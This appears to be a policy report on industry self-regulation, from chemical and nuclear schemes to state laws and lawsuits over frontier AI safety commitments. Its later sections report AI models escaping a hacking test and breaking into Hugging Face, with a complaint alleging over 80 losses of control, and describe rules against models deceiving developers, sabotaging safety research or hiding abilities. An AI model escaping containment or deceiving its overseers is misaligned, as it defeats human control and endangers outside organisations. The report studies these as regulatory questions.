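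Members also improved more slowly than outsiders. Compared with the late 1980s, outsiders' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than two. This may be because the scheme led campaigners and officials to pay more attention to companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but mostly among companies that hadn't signed.

The evidence that membership slowed improvement is fairly weak. The effect was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which could have made their improvement look slower. King and Lenox were more confident that the scheme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

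Another problem is that companies chose whether to join, and those that expected trouble cutting pollution may have joined for the scheme's good name. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for pressures that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect the plant they were studying.

Suppose local rules force Dow, which owns many plants, to clean up one in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then requires less extra work, because Dow already has to do some of it. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the scheme, even though the New Jersey rules don't apply there. By comparing many plants in Louisiana's position with similar plants outside the scheme, the researchers could estimate the effect of membership itself. This doesn't work for companies with one plant, so they also used other predictors of membership,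 such as whether a company had belonged to the association before the scheme existed.

The 2013 version of the study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the scheme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts.

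The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no significant effect on pollution per employee in its main estimates, and an increase of 7% to 9% in some others. The method also assumes that companies don't transfer cleaner technology between plants. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana, the scheme would look better than it was, so such transfers can't easily explain the increase. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

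### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more encouraging result for serious accidents, meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimated that member plants had about 1.3 such accidents per 100 plants a year, 69% fewer than the 4.3 they would have had without the scheme.

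This estimate is shaky. It is based on only 304 accidents and is only weakly significant. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, so the benefit appears only after the model adjusts for the kinds of company that joined. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about a fifth as large.

Still, a scheme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, and that this saves the company money on insurance and legal claims. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports and faced questions from their peers, which may have made them pay more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and may save the company little. Under the cost model, this difference would arise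 because members kept the promises that were cheap to keep.

The scheme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began. Companies therefore had a reason to stay in the scheme even if it did little about pollution. King and Lenox note that an association can try to protect its reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of fixing the problem.

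### Expulsion and outside certification

Responsible Care's critics proposed two remedies, expelling members that didn't comply and having outsiders check the rest. Lenox bases his case for expulsion partly on a 2003 study he published with Jennifer Nash, which compared four trade associations' schemes. The comparison can't settle the matter, because the industries differ in many other ways.

Nash describes an association that did remove companies. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members sell and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, suspended several companies that missed a reporting deadline in 1992. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 the association removed three companies that refused an outside review of their policies. After it introduced inspections by an outside firm in 1998, it removed nine more that refused to be inspected.

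Distributors accepted these rules because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors they used. One shared inspection was less trouble than a separate one for every manufacturer, and a distributor that failed to satisfy manufacturers could lose their business. That risk gave the association a deterrent against leaving that the manufacturers' own scheme lacked. But Nash adds that researchers still needed to find out whether stricter enforcement had improved distributors' environmental performance.

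The manufacturers' association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the scheme "achieve its promise".

Later studies have not found the improvement he hoped for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. A 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado had reported a reduction, but the published version did not. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

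One likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but didn't require any particular result. A company could have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. Certifiers were also often checking work that the law required even of companies outside the scheme. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws covered 13% of the scheme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

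Auditors under the White House Accord have a more demanding task, because they are to assess whether a company's controls work, but they too may be checking the company against standards it set for itself.

### The industry's defence

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6% and their greenhouse gas intensity by 14% since 2017. It also reports that outside auditors check nearly 1,200 member facilities.

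These figures don't show that the scheme caused the improvement, because they don't include companies outside it. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the years King and Lenox studied, yet members did no better than outsiders. Greenhouse gas intensity, or emissions per unit of output, can also fall while total emissions rise.

A better defence of the scheme is that studies of pollution miss much of what it covers. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized member companies, nearly all of which had become more involved with their local communities. All 16 said they now required much more of their distributors. Some described Responsible Care as a new way of thinking, while others said it had mainly led them to document what they already did. These accounts are self-reported, but they suggest that the scheme changed how members dealt with outsiders more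 than how they worked inside the plant.

### How the nuclear institute works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its founding chairman said the utilities had realised that an event at any plant could affect all the others, and that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King quote him from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute.

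INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and discusses their findings with the utility's chief executive. In the 1980s it rated plants from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but Rees describes how its president showed them to every utility's chief executive at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poor rating then had to face colleagues whose businesses would suffer if his plant had an accident.

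Insurance gives utilities another reason to stay in INPO. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (1988) explains that federal rules require reactor owners to insure against damage to their own sites. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has made INPO membership a condition of cover. A utility that left INPO would therefore have to find another insurer.

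The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses and inspects reactors. It can fine a utility or order it to shut a plant, whether or not the utility belongs to INPO.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how well these pressures worked. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to a member of the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), later forwarded the letter to the NRC.

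INPO warned the chief executive in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. It inspected again a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 INPO sent a team to check on progress, and Pate met the company's two most senior executives privately. In June the regulator, the NRC, fined the company $200,000 over repeated operator errors. In October INPO inspected the plant again, found some improvement and raised its rating to 4.

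On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut both reactors after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. According to the company's investigation, almost all control room operators faced allegations that they had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Some had reportedly played video games. INPO had spent more than two years warning the company without solving the problem, and had raised the plant's rating less than six months before the shutdown.

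INPO seems to have had more influence once the plant was closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might persuade the NRC to let it restart the reactors, but that the company hadn't changed its basic approach to managing them. Its executives continued to blame the trouble mainly on the plant. In December they refused to let INPO see the files of their internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted.

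Pate sent his letter to the board in January 1988. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, writing that it raised "no new substantive issues" but accepting that the company's response had been inadequate. Austin resigned five days later, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). The company brought in new managers and reorganised its nuclear business. The NRC later wrote that the company had produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

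The reactors had been shut for more than 18 months when the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) appeared in October 1988. A shutdown that long is a much larger penalty than embarrassment in front of other executives.

Suppose that fixing a plant's management costs a utility 30, while the embarrassment of ignoring INPO is as bad for it as losing 5. A utility that fears only its peers does nothing. If there is also a 10% chance that the regulator will shut the plant, at a cost of 400, the expected loss from ignoring INPO rises to 45, so the utility fixes the management. Philadelphia Electric may have thought a shutdown was unlikely until the regulator ordered one.

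### Why nuclear operators stay

King and Lenox discuss why INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care struggled, drawing largely on Rees. The table compares the two schemes in their early years.

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Companies assessed themselves, with optional reviews from the mid-1990s | INPO's teams inspected plants, and so did the NRC |
| Shared fate | An accident hurt the whole industry's reputation | An accident could threaten every reactor's future |
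| Number of companies | 130 to 160 in King and Lenox's data | A few dozen |
| Competition | Members competed for customers | Regulation limited competition between utilities |
| Regulator's power | Laws covered few of the scheme's activities at first | The NRC could fine a utility or shut its plant |

The number of companies matters because a small group can notice and pressure a member that falls behind. Limited competition makes it easier for companies to share safety lessons, since a utility doesn't lose customers by helping another run its reactor well. It may also have made safety work more affordable, because utilities with regulated prices could often pass their costs on to customers.

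The regulator probably matters most. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a member. INPO can therefore threaten a utility with serious consequences without fining or expelling it. The Peach Bottom case supports this view, but the two industries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each difference contributed.

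A utility would also gain little by leaving INPO. It would still have to obey the NRC, so it would save only the cost of what INPO requires beyond the law. It would lose INPO's help in learning from other plants' mistakes and have to replace its insurance. Leaving soon after a bad inspection would invite questions from the NRC.

Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI companies are few and have reason to fear one another's accidents. But they compete much more intensely, and in the United States they have no regulator with powers like the NRC's. If they copied INPO's private inspections without such a regulator, the result might resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

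### Objections to the nuclear model

INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure. Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but nearly every American operator joined at about the same time, so researchers have no comparable group of non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a common problem in industries with few companies. Regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so either INPO or the stricter rules could have made reactors safer.

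Serious reactor accidents are also too rare to show whether INPO worked. Suppose 100 reactors each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year. Over ten years, there is a 37% chance of no serious accident (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even if nobody makes any improvements. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that INPO had worked. Researchers can count smaller incidents instead, but those may not predict serious accidents well.

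Secrecy is the other main objection. People who lived near Peach Bottom bore much of the risk but had no access to INPO's ratings while the plant was running. In a letter that Senator D'Amato (1990) passed on, a citizens' group that wanted to close a reactor in New York State complained about INPO's role in regulation. If a regulator relies on private inspections, the public can't easily judge whether those inspections are strict enough.

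Philadelphia Electric tried to withhold its investigation files from INPO even though the institute kept its findings private. INPO's supporters can still plausibly argue that operators speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, and a public rating might encourage a utility to hide its problems. But shared fate can also discourage openness, because a scandal at one plant hurts every member, and the members fund the institute. They have good reason to want a bad plant fixed, but also to keep the public from hearing about it.

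## Laws that hold AI companies to their published promises

Frontier AI has no federal regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but California and New York have passed laws that fall between a voluntary code and detailed regulation. The laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides which tests to run and how much risk to accept.

### What California requires

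California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but the duties don't cover an equally dangerous model built with less computing. Starting by January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

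A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally. The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

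A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. That should prevent many of the unexplained rewrites that Zhu documented, although nobody has to approve the company's reasons. When a company releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the public will get a yearly summary without company names.

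The Act also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the cost model, these rules raise p_in, the chance that someone catches a company breaking its promise.

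The penalty, f_in, is fairly small. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. One such fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and at most 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Act doesn't define how to count violations, so a long breach might lead to several million dollars in fines. A public lawsuit would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

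### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version, which copies much of California's wording, on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the negotiators lowered the fines and dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection that had been in earlier drafts.

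The table uses the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how the company "handles" the same ten |
| Material changes | New text and justification within 30 days | The same |
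| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on these risks | None in the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can add requirements | The legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

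The new office may matter more than the higher fines, because it can require further reports from developers without a new law and the large developers pay its costs. New York's Attorney General could also use the words "in detail" to argue against a framework that contains very little, though no court has yet considered how much detail is enough.

### Whether federal law has displaced them

Federal law has not displaced either Act. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported on 26 October 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, although the White House wants to stop states from writing their own. A president can tell federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, but can't repeal them by executive order.

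Congress could override these state laws, and SB 53 yields to any federal law that does. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would give companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The two drafts would have very different effects on safety. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a federal system at least as strong as the one the company proposes.

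### The company still writes the promise

The main gap in both laws is that a company can comply by promising little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. Neither law requires a company to pause at any level of danger. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks regardless of what they have promised.

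Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $10 million. Before the law, the expected penalty for quietly breaking the promise was $2 million, so the company broke it. The law raises that penalty to $12 million, so the company would now comply if it had no other option. But if it can rewrite the promise and publish a justification, losing only $3 million from bad publicity, it will do that instead. The public then has a more accurate picture of the company's plans, which has some value, but the company's models are no safer.

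A company can also keep its legal promises in one document and its voluntary ones in another. On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that it was the first major technology company to publish such a plan. Anthropic said the law would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The legal document did not prevent this, although Anthropic made the change openly and discussed it at length.

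SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a voluntary policy. The Act also defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could describe a voluntary policy too. A court may eventually have to decide whether a company with two such documents must follow both.

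There is little evidence that the law has made frameworks vaguer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their clauses about competitors in early 2025, months before California enacted SB 53, and Anthropic mainly blamed competition for its change. Separate documents may even help, if they let a company try ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one it misses.

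### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

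OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and said this model had not shown such autonomy. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

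Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the rule's wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

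The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding seems to have followed. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. A company that can interpret vague wording in its own favour in a safety report may be able to narrow a commitment without formally changing its framework.

Strict enforcement could discourage companies from classifying their models cautiously. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold. If a cautious classification creates legal duties that a less cautious one would avoid, companies have a reason to wait for such evidence. Williams and Freund saw the same problem in Anthropic's old policy.

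### An attack that the reporting rule may not cover

SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three of the Act's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

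The Act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so KQED went a little too far in reporting that the Act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The test arguably led to the fourth kind of incident, but the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and didn't just exploit a flaw in its systems.

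The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and quoted an expert who said tougher rules might also protect its lead over competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives.

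### Consumer protection law

Officials can also use much older laws against a company that breaks a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the order.

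This law applies to promises in blog posts and advertisements as well as in formal frameworks, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its policy into two documents. But the law works better against false claims about what a company does now than against promises it later withdraws. A company that says it monitors every test, and doesn't, has probably deceived people, but it is harder to accuse a company that sincerely promises to pause and later withdraws the promise openly. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom choose a chatbot without reading a safety framework.

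On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an unnamed Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

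In August, several state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have broken consumer protection law. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", while it ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies and had admitted losing control of its models more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

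The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The older laws probably appealed to the state partly because they let it ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework.

### The incentive to promise less

A company will think harder before making a promise if breaking it costs more. Suppose two companies would each gain 5 in sales and recruitment from a safety promise. The careful one has a 10% chance of breaking it, perhaps through a mistake, and the careless one has a 60% chance.

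| Penalty for a broken promise | Careful company's expected penalty | Careless company's expected penalty | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | Both |
| 20 | 2 | 12 | Only the careful company |
| 80 | 8 | 48 | Neither |

A moderate penalty for breaking promises makes them more informative, because careless companies stop making them, but a very high penalty deters careful companies too. Officials can't easily find the right level, since they don't know how likely each company is to break its promises. Companies can also respond by making a promise vaguer instead of dropping it. For example, "We will test every model for help with biological weapons before release" might become "we take a rigorous approach to biological risk", which is almost impossible to break.

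California partly deals with this by requiring large developers to publish something on each of the ten subjects. It also exempts misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The exemption doesn't cover failures to follow the framework, so a company that promises a demanding test and misses it by accident could still be fined.

One proposed remedy is *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, under which licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate. A company would then gain less by writing a framework that is easy to meet, provided that the assessors were willing to fail it. Another approach is California's nuisance claim, which concerns the danger that OpenAI allegedly created. A company can't avoid that kind of claim by promising less.

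## What deters withdrawal: a comparison of the cases

Penalties for broken promises can lead companies to promise less or to leave, so an organiser also has to make leaving unattractive. The table compares nine arrangements.

| Arrangement | Legal backstop | Outside checks | Visible exit | Cost imposed on outsiders | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU disinformation code | None at first, then the Digital Services Act | Yearly audits from July 2025 | Yes | Warnings of closer scrutiny | Twitter left, and four others dropped 31% of their measures |
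| EU code for AI models | AI Act | The AI Office can test models | Only by comparing lists of signatories | Paperwork, perhaps more questions and tests | No major signatory left, xAI signed one chapter and Meta none |
| White House pledges, 2023 | None | None | No procedure | None | No announced exits, patchy evidence of compliance |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Auditors that the companies hire | No procedure | None formally | Six signed, and the first deadlines fall on 31 December |
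| Company safety frameworks | Partial, in California and the EU | Few | Often not | Not applicable | Most of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | None in the US, climate law in the EU | Few | Yes | None, and US politicians threatened members instead | Large banks left within weeks of one another |
| Responsible Care | Little at first, more later | Compulsory from 2005 | Only by leaving the trade association | Loss of the association's other benefits | Most stayed, with no sign of lower pollution |
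| Chemical distributors' scheme | General law | Inspections from 1998 | Yes | Lost business with manufacturers | Most accepted inspection, and the association removed those that refused |
| Nuclear institute (INPO) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Inspections by the institute and the regulator | Yes, to the insurer and regulator | Loss of insurance, questions from the regulator | Operators stayed |

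The most consistent pattern is that companies stayed when nobody inspected them, but some left or promised less when organisers introduced audits or deadlines. Without inspections, companies did part of the work, as with the 2023 pledges, the early disinformation code and the early years of Responsible Care. The platforms cut their commitments just before audits began, some chemical manufacturers reportedly resigned, and nine distributors accepted removal rather than undergo inspection.

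Companies also tend to avoid a formal exit if they can change their promises instead. The evidence for this comes from two cases, the disinformation code and the safety frameworks, but the pattern makes sense because rewriting a promise attracts less attention than leaving.

The effect of a legal backstop is less clear. Large companies have mostly stayed in codes that overlap substantially with the law, as in nuclear power and the EU's code for AI models. But Responsible Care also kept most of its members when the law covered few of its activities, probably because it required little of them. Low turnover alone therefore doesn't show that companies are deterred from leaving.

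Other conclusions depend on one case each. The evidence on insurance comes only from the nuclear industry, the evidence on demanding customers only from the distributors, and the evidence that departures spread mainly from the banks. The nuclear institute also had a strong regulator, frequent inspections and few members, so nobody can say how much the insurance contributed.

### Closer scrutiny and lighter penalties

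Closer scrutiny of outsiders raises p_out, the chance that an outsider gets into legal trouble, and having to answer officials' questions raises a, the outsider's paperwork. The best measurement is from 33/50, the American toxic emissions programme, where inspections of companies outside it rose by 8%. The EU has threatened something similar for AI. Uncertainty can add to the burden, because an outsider doesn't know which alternative methods officials will accept. Lawyers at William Fry thought the EU's AI code would create this problem for companies that didn't sign, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

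This deterrent fails if regulators pay just as much attention to signatories as to other companies. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The questions were reasonable, but they show that signing doesn't spare a company much scrutiny after an incident.

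Deterrence also fails if officials can't check what companies outside the code tell them. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties in the EU rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Otherwise, a company outside the code could submit a well-written document and face little further trouble.

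Lighter penalties for signatories increase the difference between being in a code and being outside it, which the cost model includes in f_out. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine (European Commission, *Article 101*). The article doesn't require the fine to be lower or specify the size of any reduction. A company that promised a safeguard and then neglected it might deserve a larger fine, because it knew what to do.

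Reducing fines for companies that sign a code can weaken compliance. Suppose a legally required safeguard costs 8, and a company without it has a 25% chance of a fine of 40. A non-signatory would expect to pay 10 in fines without the safeguard, so it installs it. If signatories pay half the fine, a signatory would expect to pay 5, so it skips the safeguard. Officials could avoid this by reserving the discount for companies that kept their commitments or promptly reported their own failures.

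Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep promises to police themselves. Some American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act had committed to find, report and correct their own violations under a federal programme that offered reduced fines. Short and Toffel used data on facilities covered by the Act from 1993 to 2003 to test whether those that made this commitment then improved their compliance.

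Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement backed by penalties.

Surveillance helped, but explicit threats didn't. One possible explanation is that a company that volunteers under general surveillance often intends to keep its commitment, while one that signs after a threat may only want the threat to go away. The threatened companies may also have been less willing to begin with, and a study of this kind can't fully separate the two explanations.

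The result for competitors seems particularly relevant to AI developers, who often say they can't take precautions that their rivals skip. It suggests that regulators should regularly inspect the whole industry, not just the companies that refuse to sign. Air pollution is easier to inspect than AI safety, though, and the Clean Air Act was an established law with experienced inspectors.

### Making an exit slower

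An organiser could require a company to explain publicly why it is leaving and to wait some months before its exit takes effect. The explanation would raise r, the damage to the company's reputation, by letting critics and staff examine its reasons. The wait would postpone the savings from no longer complying. The EU codes and the White House Accord require neither step for a full withdrawal. California's rule on changes to safety frameworks comes closest, but it lets companies give their reasons after the change.

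The evidence is mixed on whether giving public reasons deters withdrawal. Democracy Reporting International used LinkedIn's own risk assessment to rebut the company's reasons for cutting its commitments to the disinformation code, but LinkedIn did not reverse the cuts. Public reasons help outsiders judge a decision, but they deter a company only if somebody important to it reads them and objects.

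No case tests a notice period, but the Net-Zero Banking Alliance gives some idea of what one might do. If the alliance had required six months' notice, Goldman Sachs would have remained a member until June 2025 and the other big American banks until June or July, and the alliance could have negotiated with them during that time. But the banks' main problem was political pressure on members, so a forced wait would have exposed them to it for longer, and some might have refused to join on those terms. Notice can also help an exit spread. If companies can give notice and cancel it later, one company's notice may lead all its competitors to give notice as a precaution, and the organiser would then have to persuade each of them to stay.

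*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a much firmer arrangement, using special devices to control AI computing hardware. A company could commit its hardware to a set of rules for a fixed period, during which even the company couldn't cancel them. Other companies could verify the commitment and make the same one in return. Each would renew before its current term ended, so a missed renewal would warn the others. If terms lasted 12 months and companies renewed them six months early, the others would have six months to respond before a departing company's commitment expired.

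In the cost model, this rules out leaving until the term ends, which is good if the rules are right but dangerous otherwise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments by AI systems can prevent people from correcting high-stakes mistakes and can make extortion easier. A rule against large training runs, for example, might stop a company from retraining a model to remove a serious flaw. An emergency exception would help, but somebody would have to decide what counts as an emergency, and Anthropic's experience with exceptions is not encouraging.

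Duties that continue after a company leaves a code work differently, by reducing what it saves by leaving. Suppose complying costs 10 a year and being an outsider costs 4.5, so leaving saves 5.5 a year. If the company has to keep complying for two years after it leaves, it pays both costs during that time, which is 4.5 a year more than staying. It then needs more than 19 months of savings to recover the extra 9, so it comes out ahead only after about three years and eight months. A company that mainly cares about the next two years would stay.

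A sensible version for AI would cover each model a company released while it was a signatory. Even after leaving the code, the company would have to monitor that model, report incidents and protect its weights for as long as people used it. None of the nine arrangements seems to have such a term. The closest case is X, which the Commission fined after the company had left the disinformation code, but the duties X breached came from a law. A voluntary code would need an enforceable contract to bind companies after they leave, and companies that dislike long obligations might not sign it.

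### Customers and insurers

A government can choose to buy AI only from companies that belong to a code or meet an equivalent standard. This raises r, because companies that do neither lose business. The best evidence for this effect comes from the chemical distributors, which accepted inspections to keep manufacturers' business.

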